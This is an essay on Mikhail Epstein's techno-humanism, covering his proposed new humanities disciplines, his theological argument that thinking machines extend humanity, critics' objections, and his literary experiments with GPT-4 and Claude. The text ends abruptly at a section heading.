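# Mikhail Epstein's techno-humanism: humans beside intelligent machines

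## What is techno-humanism, and what work does it give the humanities?

Mikhail Epstein, born in Moscow in 1950, is a Russian-American literary scholar and philosopher of culture who writes in Russian and English. In the 1980s he organised "experiments in dialogical thinking" in Moscow, in which people wrote and thought as a group. He moved to the United States in 1990 and from 1991 taught at Emory University in Atlanta, where he is now professor emeritus. He also founded the Centre for Humanities Innovation at Durham University in England and directed it from 2012 to 2015. Much of his work since the 2000s concerns what happens to human beings and the disciplines that study them when machines take over tasks that once needed a human mind.

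Epstein calls his answer techno-humanism, the view that technology extends human creativity beyond the biological species and so belongs to the human project. It is easily confused with posthumanism and transhumanism. Posthumanism is a family of views on which the human is no longer the centre or measure of thought, or is coming to an end. Transhumanism is a movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. A transhumanist typically wants more of what people already prize, such as health and intelligence, while a posthumanist may doubt that "the human" was ever a good starting point. In his Russian essay *The Creative Disappearance of the Human*, Epstein (2009) traces posthumanism to Nietzsche's superman and then to Michel Foucault's "end of the human", and writes that the successes of computing gave the old idea a new push. He places the rise of transhumanism in the United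 States in the 1990s.

Epstein (2012) uses the word "technohumanism" in *The Transformative Humanities*, where he contrasts it with two rival views. One is posthumanism, by which he means, more narrowly than usual, the belief that intelligent machines will supersede humans as a species. His example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the nonbiological part of human intelligence to predominate by the 2030s. The other is "antitechnicism", the suspicion of technology that Epstein finds in Rousseau and Heidegger. Against both, he holds that a species that builds machines more capable than itself has expanded.

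The sorting is a little odd because it leaves out transhumanism, even though Kurzweil is usually considered a transhumanist and Epstein's own "technologically and genetically enhanced human" comes close to what transhumanists want. Epstein differs from them mostly in how he interprets the outcome. He sees the machine as still a human work, much as a vivid character is still a novelist's work.

The term "techno-humanism" appeared in the subtitle of a Russian lecture course published in 2019, *The Future of the Humanities: Techno-Humanism, Creatorics, Erotology, Electronic Philology and Other Sciences of the 21st Century*. The 2009 essay instead introduces the position as "humanology", the study of humans as one kind of thinking being among others. Epstein's *Mapping Blank Spaces*, another book on the future of the humanities, calls the field "transhuman" studies.

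The similar word "techno-humanities" can mislead, because Epstein changed its meaning. His manifesto *Towards the Techno-Humanities*, published in ARTMargins, uses it for the art of the humanities, a practical branch with no necessary link to machines. He takes "techno" from the Greek *techne*, which covered every art and craft from medicine to cookery. *A Futurist Turn in the Humanities* (Epstein, 2021) calls the practical branch the "transhumanities" and uses "techno-humanities" for the study of humans among machines, in sentences that had "humanology" as their subject in 2012. Below, "techno-humanities" has its older, clearer meaning, the practical branch.

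### The empty place in the scheme

Epstein's argument for such a branch starts from the decline of the humanities. In 2012 he cited figures showing that the share of American undergraduates majoring in English fell from 7.6 to 3.9 per cent between 1970–71 and 2003–04, and the share majoring in history from 18.5 to 10.7 per cent. He partly blames humanities scholars, arguing that during the twentieth century they turned from people to texts, and outsiders came to expect only readings and re-readings from them. In his view, philosophers once asked about the purpose of the universe and now analyse philosophical writings. Arianna Dagnino, in her review *Mikhail Epstein, The Transformative Humanities*, found the book highly stimulating and expected more than one academic to find it annoying.

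Epstein then compares three branches of knowledge by what people do with them.

| What it studies | Branch of knowledge | Practice that changes what it studies |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Natural sciences | Technology |
| Society | Social sciences | Politics |
| Culture | Humanities | ? |

Engineers use physics to change the natural world, and politicians act on the society that social scientists describe, but Epstein says nobody has a matching role for culture. He makes this comparison at the start of the manifesto and again in the 2012 book and the 2021 article.

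Epstein does not accept art as the missing branch, because poems and paintings are what the humanities study, just as physics studies nature. He rejects creative writing courses for the same reason. He also rejects the "applied humanities". In 2021 he lists arts management, librarianship, museum work and the digitising of archives under that heading, and objects that they bring existing culture to the public without changing it.

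Epstein wants a practice that grows out of theory. The ARTMargins manifesto describes three levels of cultural work. On the first, a poet transforms language; on the second, a scholar builds a theory of poetry; on the third, someone uses that theory to start a new kind of poetry. His example of the third level is Russian Symbolism, around 1900. Dmitry Merezhkovsky, Vyacheslav Ivanov and Andrei Bely wrote Symbolist literature and theorised about symbols. They also turned the style into a movement by issuing manifestos, founding journals and presses, and holding readings. Chekhov worked only on the first level, and the philologist Alexander Veselovsky only on the second.

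The manifesto is Epstein's favourite example of this third kind of work. He borrows from J. L. Austin, the philosopher of language, the idea that some utterances perform an act instead of describing one, as when a priest pronounces a couple married. Declaring a new literary movement is likewise an attempt to create it. In 1921 a Russian group called the Nichevoki ("Nothingists") proclaimed a movement, but Epstein records that they won no significant support. A manifesto succeeds only if other people take it up, and the same test applies to Epstein's own proposals.

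### Disciplines that do not yet exist

Epstein has invented a large number of disciplines, and they differ a good deal in how far they fit the empty place.

Translinguistics fits best because it has a body of scholarship, a practice that draws on it, and a resulting change in culture. While linguists study languages, translinguists would make or redirect them. The model is Ludwik Zamenhof, who compared existing languages and in 1887 published Esperanto, with a grammar and vocabulary drawn from Romance, Germanic and Slavic sources. The 2021 article estimates that Esperanto has one to two million speakers. Epstein adds Eliezer Ben-Yehuda, who revived Hebrew as a spoken language, and he also counts programming languages and the invented languages of Tolkien and *Star Trek*.

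Technosophia, a union of philosophy with technology, would give metaphysicians a job designing virtual worlds. Epstein points out that every computer game already rests on answers to metaphysical questions, such as how many dimensions its world has, how cause and effect are related in it, and what counts as the death of an avatar, the figure that stands for the player. Programmers now settle these questions in passing, and he thinks their worlds are "metaphysically so plain" as a result. Under his proposal, a philosopher would set a world's laws before others built it. He offers Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary planet Tlön as a sketch of such a world. Its inhabitants take the universe to be a series of mental acts and have no notion of objects in space. Some computing departments had already worked with historians on games set in Elizabethan England or the Second World War, which makes the proposal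 more plausible.

Horrology is the study of how a civilisation's achievements can turn against it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it would have branches for aviation and skyscrapers, and a third would examine why fast computer networks spread viruses when telephone networks did not. This research may be worth doing, but Epstein describes no product or practice that would come of it. Horrology adds a new object of research, so it belongs in the middle column of the scheme, beside the existing humanities, as does humanology. Epstein's programme therefore demands both new practices and new sciences, but only the demand for new practices follows from the comparison with technology and politics.

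### What each text added

The texts overlap heavily, sometimes paragraph for paragraph. The manifesto probably came before the 2012 book, which reuses and expands much of its wording. The manifesto contributed the scheme, the three levels and a first set of names, including "culturonics", modeled on "electronics", for the practical study of culture.

In the 2012 book, Epstein adds to this proposal the argument that technology extends human creative potential, as the arts and crafts do, and offers the humanities a field of action, though many scholars see it only as a threat. He also drew up a programme for a university centre whose staff would found disciplines and revive short forms such as theses, aphorisms and fragments. He complains that academic journals print only articles and reviews, so none would publish Marx's two pages of theses on Feuerbach today.

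The best source on the 2019 lecture course is *Technohumanistic Manifesto of the Future*, by a critic, Vladimir Bliznekov (2019). He reports that Epstein uses the word *gumanistika* there to cover the human sciences together with the technologies that should grow from them. Epstein also ranks the manifesto above the scholarly monograph, Bliznekov reports, calling the manifesto the first word of a theory and the monograph its last. Much else seems unchanged. Bliznekov quotes a definition of technosophia as a discipline that thinks out first principles and then puts them into practice in other kinds of matter, life and mind, which matches the 2012 definition almost exactly.

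The 2021 article defines what the practical branch would produce, which the earlier versions did not do. Epstein describes a humanistic invention as an idea that can be realised in cultural practices, movements or forms of creative cooperation. Unlike a masterpiece, it has to be a principle that other people can use. He writes that *Anna Karenina*, though perhaps the greatest of novels, is not an invention, while Nikolai Karamzin's modest story "Poor Liza" (1792) is one because it began Russian Sentimentalism. He sorts inventions by field, by scale (a whole language or a single word) and by how deliberate they are. Edgar Allan Poe started the detective story without setting out to found a genre, whereas Oulipo, the group of French writers and mathematicians founded in 1960, regularly set out to devise new literary forms.

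### Meaning and values for machines

There is little evidence that Epstein gives the humanities the task of supplying thinking machines with meaning and values. The relevant passages are few and indirect, and nearly all come from the 2012 book.

In the introduction, Epstein writes of a "vacuum of human meaning and purpose" that technology cannot fill and the humanities will not. This vacuum is in society, and he does not discuss filling one in machines there. A few pages later, he argues that artificial intelligence, cybernetics and neuropsychology all depend on the humanities' concern with how a consciousness reflects on itself, "be it that of God, human, or machine". He claims that the highest technology can exist only if it can learn what it means "to be itself". That would make the humanities a source of knowledge about selfhood for the people who build such systems, but he does not explain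 there how they would get this knowledge from humanities scholars.

Epstein is most concrete when he describes how a virtual world is made. The philosopher "formulates its foundational laws", and technical specialists carry them out. Epstein warns that if philosophers stay away, software engineers will end up doing philosophy without meaning to. This division of labour between humanists and engineers applies to the structure of an artificial world but doesn't cover the conduct of an artificial mind.

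At the end of the book, Epstein explicitly gives the humanities two tasks, both concerning people. The first is to preserve what scientific instruments cannot register: personality, soul and spirit, and the beauty of ordinary, irregular language. The second is to develop the human potential that science and technology open up. His plan for a university centre includes artificial intelligence as a problem to address "from the humanistic perspective" together with philosophers, theologians and computer scientists. Olga Popova (2018), in *Prospects for the Humanities in the Context of the Development of Future Technologies*, reads similar words in his Russian book of 2016 as a plan to create an artificial intelligence of a humanistic kind. The English wording describes a less ambitious plan, and neither the manifesto nor the 2021 article goes further. Epstein does not ask humanists in any of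 these passages to take part in what AI researchers call alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals and values that people intend.

### Objections

Bliznekov's main objection is that the third row of the scheme was never empty. He argues that philosophy has had a practice since Aristotle, namely ethics and politics, and that political science itself descends from philosophical theories. In his view, Epstein assigns a practice of philosophy, the oldest of the humanities, to the much younger social sciences and then claims it is missing.

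This is a strong objection to the scheme as drawn. Epstein had already partly conceded it in a 2012 footnote, where he allows that practice often comes before theory. Medicine, for example, is older than physiology, and political life is older than the study of society. If politics is not simply applied social science, the three rows are no longer neatly parallel. Epstein's 2021 list of inventions weakens the parallel further, because its inventions of philosophy include dialectics, phenomenology and deconstruction, which philosophers produced in the ordinary course of doing philosophy.

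Epstein's narrower claim holds up, that universities have departments that study manifestos but none that teach people to write them. He likes to imagine Nietzsche failing to get a junior post today with *Thus Spake Zarathustra* as his credentials. It is less clear whether universities should change this. Zamenhof was an eye doctor and Marinetti, the founder of Futurism, was a poet, and neither needed a department. Epstein replies in the 2012 book that inventors outside the academy lack funds and students, and that the humanities lose even more from their absence than the inventors do. That is plausible, but the movements he most admires had no such help.

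Bliznekov also thinks the programme would destroy what it is meant to save. For the Greeks, philosophy was knowledge of what exists independently of human making, and *techne* ranked below it. If the two were merged, philosophy would have to die once more so that its offspring could live, as Auguste Comte had wished in the nineteenth century. He concludes that anyone may practise techno-humanities, just as anyone may write science fiction, but that this doesn't mean all the humanities must become something similar.

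This objection is stronger against technosophia than against the rest. In 2012 Epstein called it "preposterous" to set traditional scholarship against projective thinking, and in 2021 he wanted invention to accompany scholarship. Bliznekov's own history also weakens his case a little. He describes how physics has been merging with technology since Bacon and Newton, and few people would conclude that physics has stopped being a science. He is also not always a careful reader, and seems to confuse the Austin of speech-act theory with John Austin, the nineteenth-century jurist. Epstein's 2021 article does not mention his review.

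Popova, who works at the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, calls Epstein's project technocentric and says that it makes the human being an instrument, an object for technology to work on. As part of her evidence, she cites the 2016 book's forecast of "anthropoparks", guarded territories where humans might live on as wild nature does in reserves. But Epstein qualifies that forecast with "perhaps", and preservation is the first of his two tasks, so "instrument" looks too strong. She is right, though, that he will not defend a fixed human nature, since he calls the belief in one a fallacy.

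Her alternative is the Institute of Man, which the philosopher Ivan Frolov founded in Moscow in 1991. Its scholars aimed to think through in advance the situations that new biomedical techniques would create, and to respond quickly to the threats. Frolov wanted humanists to assess a technology before people have to live with it, whereas Epstein wants them to help invent what comes next. But Epstein's horrology would also have fit the institute's work.

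The most obvious complaint is that Epstein names disciplines without founding them. Bliznekov only touches on it, when he remarks that the synthesis of philosophy and technology lies in the future and Epstein has already thought up its name. Epstein anticipated the complaint, admitting in 2012 that readers may find his new words "excessive and even annoying" and that none of the disciplines has any academic standing. His defence is that a word can come before the thing it names. "Utopia" and "communism" were speculative terms before they acquired a history. In 1623 Francis Bacon listed sciences that he thought were missing, including one on the expansion of states, and centuries later geopolitics appeared.

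A discipline's name can come before the discipline, as in these cases, but this does not prove that the discipline exists because of the name, and Epstein picks his examples from words that lasted. He has at least tried to provide more than names. The Durham centre matched the plan in his book, and in 2021 he proposed an online repository for new ideas in the humanities, modelled on the physicists' preprint repository, and a joint curriculum in philosophy, intellectual history, language, literature, art and religion. But in 2012 he wrote that semiurgy (the making of new signs), horrology and their sister disciplines had no specialists, dedicated journals or departments. In 2021, six years after his term at Durham ended, he wrote nearly the same sentence about horrology and the study of humans among machines.

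## Why does he think that thinking machines extend humanity?

Humanology rests on a claim about what happens to people once their machines begin to think, which Epstein set out most fully in his 2009 essay on the "creative disappearance" of the human. He starts from Ray Kurzweil's forecast that by the end of the twenty-first century most of the world's inhabitants will be artificial minds, programs that move from computer to computer and control several bodies at once. In this forecast, the minds merge and divide so easily that nobody can say how many people live on Earth. Epstein accepts much of this but rejects the conclusion that the human stage of history is over, and he notes how close "posthuman" is to "posthumous".

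### From God to human to machine

For his argument, Epstein borrows the Christian idea of kenosis, from the Greek for "emptying". The term goes back to Paul's letter to the Philippians, where Christ empties himself to take human form. Epstein widens it to cover the creation of the world. In his account, God first makes a world separate from himself, with its own laws and creatures that have free will, and later becomes one of those creatures.

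Jewish and Christian theologians see natural laws and human freedom as compatible with a creator. For them, a free creature shows how much its creator was able to give. They also hold that God made humans in his own image. Epstein reasons that, if so, humans may be able to pass on the freedom they received by making minds that think and act without them. He calls this passing of freedom from God to humans to artificial minds a creative relay. Even a wilful machine could then deepen our idea of humanity, because it would show what its makers could do.

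Epstein compares the relation between humanology and posthumanism to that between theology and atheism. An atheist takes human freedom to mean that God is dead, and a militant posthumanist takes a machine's freedom to mean that man is dead. A theologian instead sees human freedom as God's success as a creator, and a humanologist likewise sees a machine's freedom as a human success.

The analogy shows only that a machine's independence does not prove its makers are finished, just as human freedom does not prove atheism. It doesn't prove the opposite either, since believers and atheists can agree that people are free and still disagree about God for other reasons. The analogy is also imperfect, because atheists deny that there ever was a creator, whereas no posthumanist denies that humans existed and built the machines. The open question is whether humans will still be around afterwards.

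The analogy is weakest on that question. In Christian teaching, Christ dies and rises again, and God remains God throughout. Epstein draws on the resurrection when he writes that humans who exhaust themselves in their machines gain a new, "superhuman" life in them. But Christ returns in person, while humans would return only as what they had made. God also empties himself into a weaker form to raise humans up, whereas in Epstein's account humans empty themselves into something with a better memory, a quicker mind and a longer life than their own. Once they have handed their work to these stronger successors, humans may not be able to regain their former position as God can.

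Epstein (2013), in *Technology as a New Theology*, also runs the analogy in the other direction and presents "technotheism", the view that technology gives new grounds for belief in God. The 2009 essay already contains the main idea, that people who build things that run without them know from experience how a maker can stay out of sight. This weakens one argument for atheism, that a world which runs by itself needs no maker, but it adds little evidence that God exists. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that if the world resembles a human product, it may just as well have had a team of makers, or an incompetent one. The argument also risks circularity, because Epstein uses God's relation to humans to explain what machines mean for us and then uses machines to make God more credible.

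### Pico against Nietzsche

Epstein finds the same pattern in the history of humanism. Nietzsche's prophet Zarathustra tells a crowd that man is something to surpass, and that all beings so far have created something higher than themselves. Epstein replies that only humans have done this. Fish, snakes and deer have created nothing above themselves, he argues, whereas humans make things more beautiful and more lasting than they are. He finds a more accurate account in Giovanni Pico della Mirandola's Renaissance oration on human dignity, where God tells Adam that he alone has no fixed place or form, and can choose to sink to the level of the beasts or rise to the divine. Epstein says that Pico's view of man, without the religion, is Nietzsche's. The superman would then be another human work, and going beyond the human would itself be very human. So Epstein prefers the word "transhumanism" to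 "posthumanism", and sees no real conflict between transhumanism and humanism.

Nietzsche's line can also be read more loosely. Our ape-like ancestors produced something beyond themselves in the sense that we came from them, but they did not design us, and nobody would call us their achievement. So Epstein needs the machines to be things that people meant to make and can recognise as their own. Pico only partly supports him here, because Pico's Adam transforms himself, while an engineer makes something else and remains an engineer. Epstein also quotes, without discussing it, Zarathustra's prediction that man will be to the superman what the ape is to man, "a laughing-stock or a painful disgrace".

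### What stays outside the machine

Epstein also has a non-theological reason for studying humans beside machines. Until recently scholars could observe only human minds, and nobody can generalise from a single case. With artificial minds for comparison, they could ask which features all minds share and which are peculiar to ours. He likens the new field, humanology, to ecology. Physicists and biologists study nature as such, while ecologists study it as part of an environment that people shape. Similarly, the humanities study people as such, while humanology would study them as part of an environment that machines shape.

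It has two branches because Epstein thinks people are moving in two directions at once. Techno-humanology deals with the functions that people hand over to machines, such as calculating, designing and storing information, and with what happens to those functions in systems that depend less and less on people. Eco-humanology deals with the human who remains, a mortal, suffering, physically imperfect and creatively gifted being that no machine reproduces.

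His example for eco-humanology is handwriting. As long as people wrote by hand to pass on information, he says, they saw nothing especially human in it. Now that keyboards do this job, someone who picks up a pen notices the movement of the hand and the touch of the paper, and through the paper a symbolic touch of the future reader. Epstein calls it a ritual dance of the hand. English now has the phrase "wet signature" for one in ink, because a "signature" may be electronic. He expects people to savour the body, the gaze and the heart-to-heart talk in a similar way, like an old wine, as they grow rarer. His observation about handwriting is a good one, because when a machine takes over a task, people can notice something in it that its usefulness had hidden.

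Epstein's forecast is bleaker when he extends the example to the whole person. From the eighteenth century onwards, he writes, Europeans felt the same nostalgia for tribal peoples and archaic cultures as they did for untouched nature. He expects modern humans to be the next object of this nostalgia, as relics of an early stage in the development of mind. The "anthropoparks" that Popova objected to are part of this forecast. They would be uncomputerised islands inside a more powerful technical environment. Epstein describes the human future as a fork between the bio-reserve and the techno-universe.

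He allows a third possibility, a happy synthesis of the biological and the technical, only in a footnote. Genetics might mediate between organic nature and technical reason, and produce forms of life that are immortal, evolve quickly and keep pace with machines. He mentions that Stanisław Lem discussed the idea in *Summa Technologiae*, and says it deserves separate treatment.

### Tools as images of the body

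By 2022 Epstein had made the idea in the footnote more central. In *The New Muses*, he describes devices as metaphors for human organs. A hammer is a metaphor for the fist, a bowl for the hand, a microscope for the eye and a computer for the brain. He traces the idea to the German philosopher Ernst Kapp, who in 1877 explained tools as projections of bodily organs, and to the Russian thinker Pavel Florensky, who developed it further. Epstein adds the distinction between metaphor and metonymy from literary study. A telephone is a metaphor for hearing because it does something similar, but a metonymy for the ear because it sits against the ear and extends its reach.

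Epstein still uses theology, but in a literary form. He sees a human being as a metaphor of God, made in God's likeness, and artificial intelligence as a second such creation, made by people in their own likeness. But he now says much less about exhaustion. He expects devices built into people, or working closely with them, to enlarge human memory and perception, and humanity to absorb what it has created. This view is closer to the partnership he would later propose than to his 2009 picture of humans as a vanishing species.

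The theory fits hammers better than wheels or nuclear reactors, which do not look much like organs. More importantly, Epstein warns in a note that a metaphor implies similarity, not identity, and that identifying the brain with a computer would be "vulgar materialism". This gives people some grounds to reject the claim that a machine could simply take their place. But it also undermines the consolation he offered in 2009, because if a thinking machine is only a likeness of its makers, a world of machines without people would contain only images of humans, as a portrait gallery does.

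### Could anything count as the end of humanity?

Epstein says in the 2009 essay that even if human reason passed entirely into artificial minds and no longer needed a living body, this would still belong to humanology. He even counts colonies of computer viruses, created through malice or error, as a degraded form of the human. But if everything that people make is human, they cannot make anything that ends humanity, and a planet full of malware would still continue the human project. Because the claim fits every outcome, it gives no reason for confidence about any of them and only settles how to use the word "human".

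Epstein says that the human properties of calculation, communication, modelling, construction, and the storage and exchange of information pass into machines, while touch, suffering and mortality do not. If the last people died and their machines carried on, everything that eco-humanology studies would be gone, and the machines would have preserved only part of what Epstein counts as human. His distinction would allow him to call that a loss, but he instead describes the exhaustion of humans as a separate species and the spread of the human beyond biology as two sides of one event, as if the spread made up for the exhaustion.

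This seems to offer little to people whom machines displace. Rediscovering handwriting is a pleasure for someone who earns a living another way, but it doesn't help a copyist who has lost the work. The reserves raise harder questions, such as who would guard the fence and whether the people inside could leave. Epstein's precedent, the peoples whom outsiders came to regard as relics, is not encouraging. In theology God chooses to empty himself, but most people whose skills pass into machines did not choose to give them up. The relay lets them take pride in what their species has achieved, and perhaps gives them new reasons to value their own bodies. Epstein was founding a discipline, not drafting social policy, but a science of what remains human could be expected to cover how people will live.

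### Kutyrev's defence of the human as a tradition

Vladimir Kutyrev, a philosopher in Nizhny Novgorod, thinks that Epstein presents a catastrophe as progress. In *The Last Kiss*, Kutyrev (2015) responds to him in a section whose title lists "Epstein and other adepts of the posthuman" alongside golems and Frankenstein. He fairly quotes a 2001 manifesto in which Epstein called people "proto-machines" and the "biological protoplasm" of technical civilisation, and he calls this extreme masochism. But he takes his main quotation from the 2009 essay out of context. It says that machines will take the lead in the evolution of reason and pull along humans, who increasingly lag behind and sometimes resist. Kutyrev prints this as Epstein's doctrine and adds that the resisting humans are people like himself. In the essay, Epstein is reporting what transhumanists expect, just before he begins to criticise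 posthumanism.

Kutyrev also says that humanology discards as past errors both the idea of man as God's image and Kant's rule that a person is always an end and never merely a means. He misreads the essay, because the whole relay depends on humans being made in God's image. It also doesn't follow that people lose their worth once scholars compare them with other kinds of mind. But Kutyrev has noticed a real danger. If reason is valuable wherever it occurs, a further argument is needed for protecting the particular beings in whom it first appeared, and the relay does not provide one.

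Kutyrev is more accurate about Epstein's habit of redefining words. He criticizes another of Epstein's disciplines, "scriptorics", the study of the human being as a writer. Epstein hoped to save the writing subject from disappearing into electronic text by redefining it as a "trans-subject" that exceeds any living individual. Kutyrev objects that Epstein keeps the word "subject" but changes its meaning. The same objection applies to humanology, which still uses the word "human" for something that remains after people are gone.

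Kutyrev bases his position on identity. In *The Uprising of the Technoids*, a 2015 conversation with A. S. Nilogov, he says that people may turn into something else, but "then it will not be us". He uses "tradition" to mean whatever keeps a thing itself while it changes, as a genome persists through changes in a living body. He accepts the old aim of perfecting people within their nature but rejects re-engineering that nature. He argues that anyone who denies human nature would have to deny that anything else has a nature, and asks whether a robot or a patch of mould is supposed to have an identity when a human being has none.

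This reply partly fails against Epstein, because he does describe a human nature. He locates it in the capacity to go beyond oneself, while Kutyrev locates it in a living creature of body and spirit, at home in a world on the scale of its senses. Most of their dispute follows from this difference, because a capacity can pass to a successor in a way that a living creature cannot. Kutyrev has the stronger position on the narrower question of who survives. When people worry about the end of humanity, they usually mean themselves and their descendants, and evidence that their talents will live on elsewhere does not address that worry.

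His alternative also has problems. He counts feminism, tolerance and new ideas about gender among the forces that are abolishing the human, so "tradition" shifts from meaning the survival of the species to meaning the survival of a particular social order. Someone could want humans to outlast their machines without wanting to preserve that order. He recommends a "conservative turn" and controlled development, and he encourages a younger author to sabotage innovation where possible, at least in education. He also admits that his side is on the defensive and short of recruits.

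The two men agree more than Kutyrev's tone suggests. Epstein noticed the phrase "wet signature", and Kutyrev noticed that people now speak of "traditional" sex and the "traditional" family. Both took the new adjective as a sign that something once universal had become one option among several. Epstein compares humans to a vanishing species, and Kutyrev closes his book by entering them in the "Red Book of Eternity", named after the register of endangered animals. Kutyrev even expects other forms of mind to appear and hopes that ours will survive beside them, as ancient organisms still live beside newer ones. He remarks that a cat does not stop catching mice because someone has invented the mousetrap. But he thinks the older form of mind will last only if people fight for it, a condition that Epstein's essay does not include.

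## How did language models change his view?

When Epstein wrote about the "creative disappearance" of the human in 2009, he had no thinking machine to talk to. The artificial minds in that essay are future beings, mostly borrowed from Kurzweil, and he asks what will be left for people once they take over. By late 2023 he was putting questions to OpenAI's language model GPT-4, and by 2025 he was crediting Anthropic's model Claude as a co-author.

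### The exchange with Koonin

*Life, Artificial Intelligence and Evolution* (Epstein and Koonin, 2024), a set of emails from the winter of 2023–24, already shows some of this change. Eugene Koonin is an evolutionary biologist at the US National Institutes of Health who uses AI in his research but says repeatedly that he is no expert on it. Epstein could have asked his opening questions in 2009, such as whether artificial life is only an intermediate stage between organic life and AI, which spreads information faster. But he prefers another possibility, which he calls "biofication", that AI will in time take on some capacities of living things. His evidence is his impression, from talking with GPT-4, that AI is open to closer ties with biology and emotional life.

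Koonin agreed with much of this. He sees no obvious limit to the complexity AI can reach, because engineers can keep adding levels to a network, although he notes that all this evolution happens inside computers. He thinks consciousness and selfhood are emergent properties of neural networks, meaning properties of the whole that its parts lack, and he expects both to appear in AI. He also thinks the consequences for life on Earth are hard to predict but "likely, devastating". Epstein did not address that remark in his reply.

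Epstein and Koonin disagreed over what the word "living" should cover. Epstein wants a discipline called biosophy that would study life in all its forms, including texts and ideas, and he proposes adding "noocaryotes", entities of intelligent life, to biology's prokaryotes and eukaryotes. Koonin would reserve the word for systems that transform chemical energy and have a metabolism and a physical boundary. Epstein suspected a double standard, since Koonin and his colleagues describe evolution itself as "learning", a word that normally implies a learner. Koonin answered that the theories of machine learning and adaptive evolution share the same mathematics, and that AI researchers were already using the word without its human associations.

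That is a good answer. The word "learning" comes with a worked-out theory, whereas Epstein offers only resemblances. He says that living cultures, like organisms, change, respond to their surroundings, surprise us and grow from within, but a forest fire also does most of these things and isn't alive. The dispute matters for his view of AI because, if texts are already alive, a machine that produces them will look alive almost by definition.

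### Two hemispheres

Epstein (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence vs. Natural Stupidity*, calls the new partnership syntellect, or co-mind. He defines it as an integrated system in which human and artificial intelligence amplify each other's strengths, and he distinguishes it from using AI as a tool. He compares it to a brain in which AI is the left hemisphere, conventionally associated with analysis, logic and concepts, and the human is the right, which handles images, feeling and space. He thinks the two should work together like a pianist's hands.

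Epstein keeps much of his old division of labour between people and machines, but he now sees them as parts of one mind, whereas in 2009 he saw them drifting apart. He now gives conversation the role that his 2009 footnote had left to genetics.

The image fits poorly with what Epstein admires in language models. He praises Claude for its verse and for recognizing the jealousy and humiliation in Dostoevsky's characters. The Moscow philosopher Vadim Rozin, who heard Epstein lecture on the subject in 2025, reports in *Artificial intelligence as a form of friendly intelligence and co-author* that Epstein considers AI stronger than people in "soft" matters such as language, associations and figures of speech. These belong largely to the right hemisphere, which the image assigns to humans. If AI does well at the work of both hemispheres, the human half of the syntellect needs some other justification.

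Epstein came closer to giving one in July 2026, in an interview with the Israeli journalist Dmitry Brikman for NEWSru.co.il. Brikman asked whether AI needs "the fiddler", apparently alluding to the Soviet comedy *Kin-dza-dza!*, in which aliens have no use for one. Epstein replied that it does, and that AI needs people even more than people need AI. In 2009 he had expected that the functions people hand over would depend on people less and less.

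The remark is true in a practical sense, because people build the models, write the texts they learn from and ask most of the questions. But this dependence could shrink, as a factory's dependence on its workers does when the owner automates their work.

Brikman also asked whether people will forget how to create, and Epstein did not think so. He said one of the best things to ask of AI is "refute me", rather than "carry out my idea", so that the person can refute it in turn. This gives the person real work to do. In his best-known experiments, however, Epstein usually gave the AI a task and admired the result.

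### The ant, the dragonfly and the bee

In one task, Epstein asked GPT and the readers of his Facebook blog to add a third character to Ivan Krylov's 1808 fable, the Russian version of the ant and the grasshopper. In Krylov's fable, a dragonfly sings all summer and the ant refuses to help her in winter. The readers' suggestions were mostly destructive. One added an entomologist with a killing jar, and another a frog that swallows both insects. GPT suggested a bee, which makes honey and also "dances" to tell other bees where the flowers are, with the moral that wisdom lies in combining work and creativity. Epstein concludes that the human mind inclines towards catastrophe, while AI, free from historical trauma, looks for ways to reconcile opposites.

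The comparison cannot support Epstein's conclusion, though the bee is a clever answer. People who comment on a well-known writer's page are performing for him and for one another, and a frog that eats everybody is a good joke. Krylov's own ending is not gentle either. GPT answered alone, and its makers had trained it partly on people's ratings of its replies, which tends to make replies agreeable. That would explain the bee without appealing to trauma. To separate the explanations, someone would have to give people and several models the same instructions, collect many anonymous answers, and show them to judges who did not know which came from people and which from models.

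Potash (2026) was less impressed by a similar cheerfulness in Claude. In *An Anatomy of AI Criticism*, he had Claude write a whole book on how AI can improve human lives, and he complains of its "anodyne optimism" and its reliance on the rhetoric of corporate management. The subject invited optimism, so his complaint is not conclusive, but it suggests that what Epstein takes for wisdom may partly be Claude's habitual tone.

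Epstein has better evidence that language models can be inventive. He cites a 2023 study by Erik Guzik and colleagues in which GPT-4 scored in the top 1 per cent for originality and fluency on the Torrance Tests, a standard measure of creative thinking. This supports his narrower claim that the models do more than repeat stock phrases, but it doesn't show that they are wiser or more peaceable than people.

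### A missing night in *The Idiot*

In the Dostoevsky experiment, Epstein asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a scene missing from *The Idiot*. Rogozhin murders Nastasya Filippovna near the end of the novel, but Dostoevsky leaves out the night before her death. The model wrote a long analysis of Dostoevsky's style and then ten versions of the scene, each about two pages long and built on a different psychological motive. In one of them, Rogozhin tells Prince Myshkin that she talked all night about Totsky, the guardian who had made her his mistress. Then she noticed the knife on the table, and her face lit up as she asked Rogozhin to set her free. The journal *Znamya* published the results in 2025 under the names of Mikhail Epstein and "Claude Sonetov".

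Epstein sees this as a new method for philology. He argues that scholars could previously only analyze a style, but can now test their analysis by having a machine use it to write something new. This is close to the practical branch he had wanted for the humanities since the ARTMargins manifesto, because a theory of Dostoevsky's style can be used to produce new prose, which can then be evidence for or against the theory.

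That works only if the prose can fail. Epstein chose the scene and judged the results himself, and he doubts that any Russian author could reproduce Dostoevsky's style so convincingly. He may be right, but he already admired the model and knew it had written the pages. Claude had also very probably learned from the novel and many commentaries on it, so success would not show that the written analysis made the difference. A better test would be to change only the analysis in the request and see whether specialists could detect the change.

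Blind comparisons also need careful interpretation. The poet Stanislav Lvovsky, in *ai and poetry*, mentions experiments in which general readers preferred machine imitations of Byron and Whitman to the real poems and found the imitations more authentic. These results make Epstein's enthusiasm easier to believe, but they also show that an imitation can convince people by matching their idea of a poet better than the poet's own work does. Lvovsky concludes, more optimistically, that being easy to imitate is one sign of a strong individual style.

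In June 2026 Epstein turned from Claude as a novelist to Claude as a critic. The title of his column for Radio Svoboda, the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, translates roughly as "A Critic Such as There Never Was". The column opens with the independent literary prize "Dar", where three books had tied for first place. Criticism of new books would be a harder test than criticism of Dostoevsky, because a model has no long tradition of commentary on them to draw on. The test also needs an outside standard. Banting (2025) used one in *Simulated Social Action*. She had ChatGPT, CoPilot and Claude each write a research article of literary criticism, then compared the articles with earlier scholars' findings on how critics build arguments.

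### "I doubt, therefore I am"

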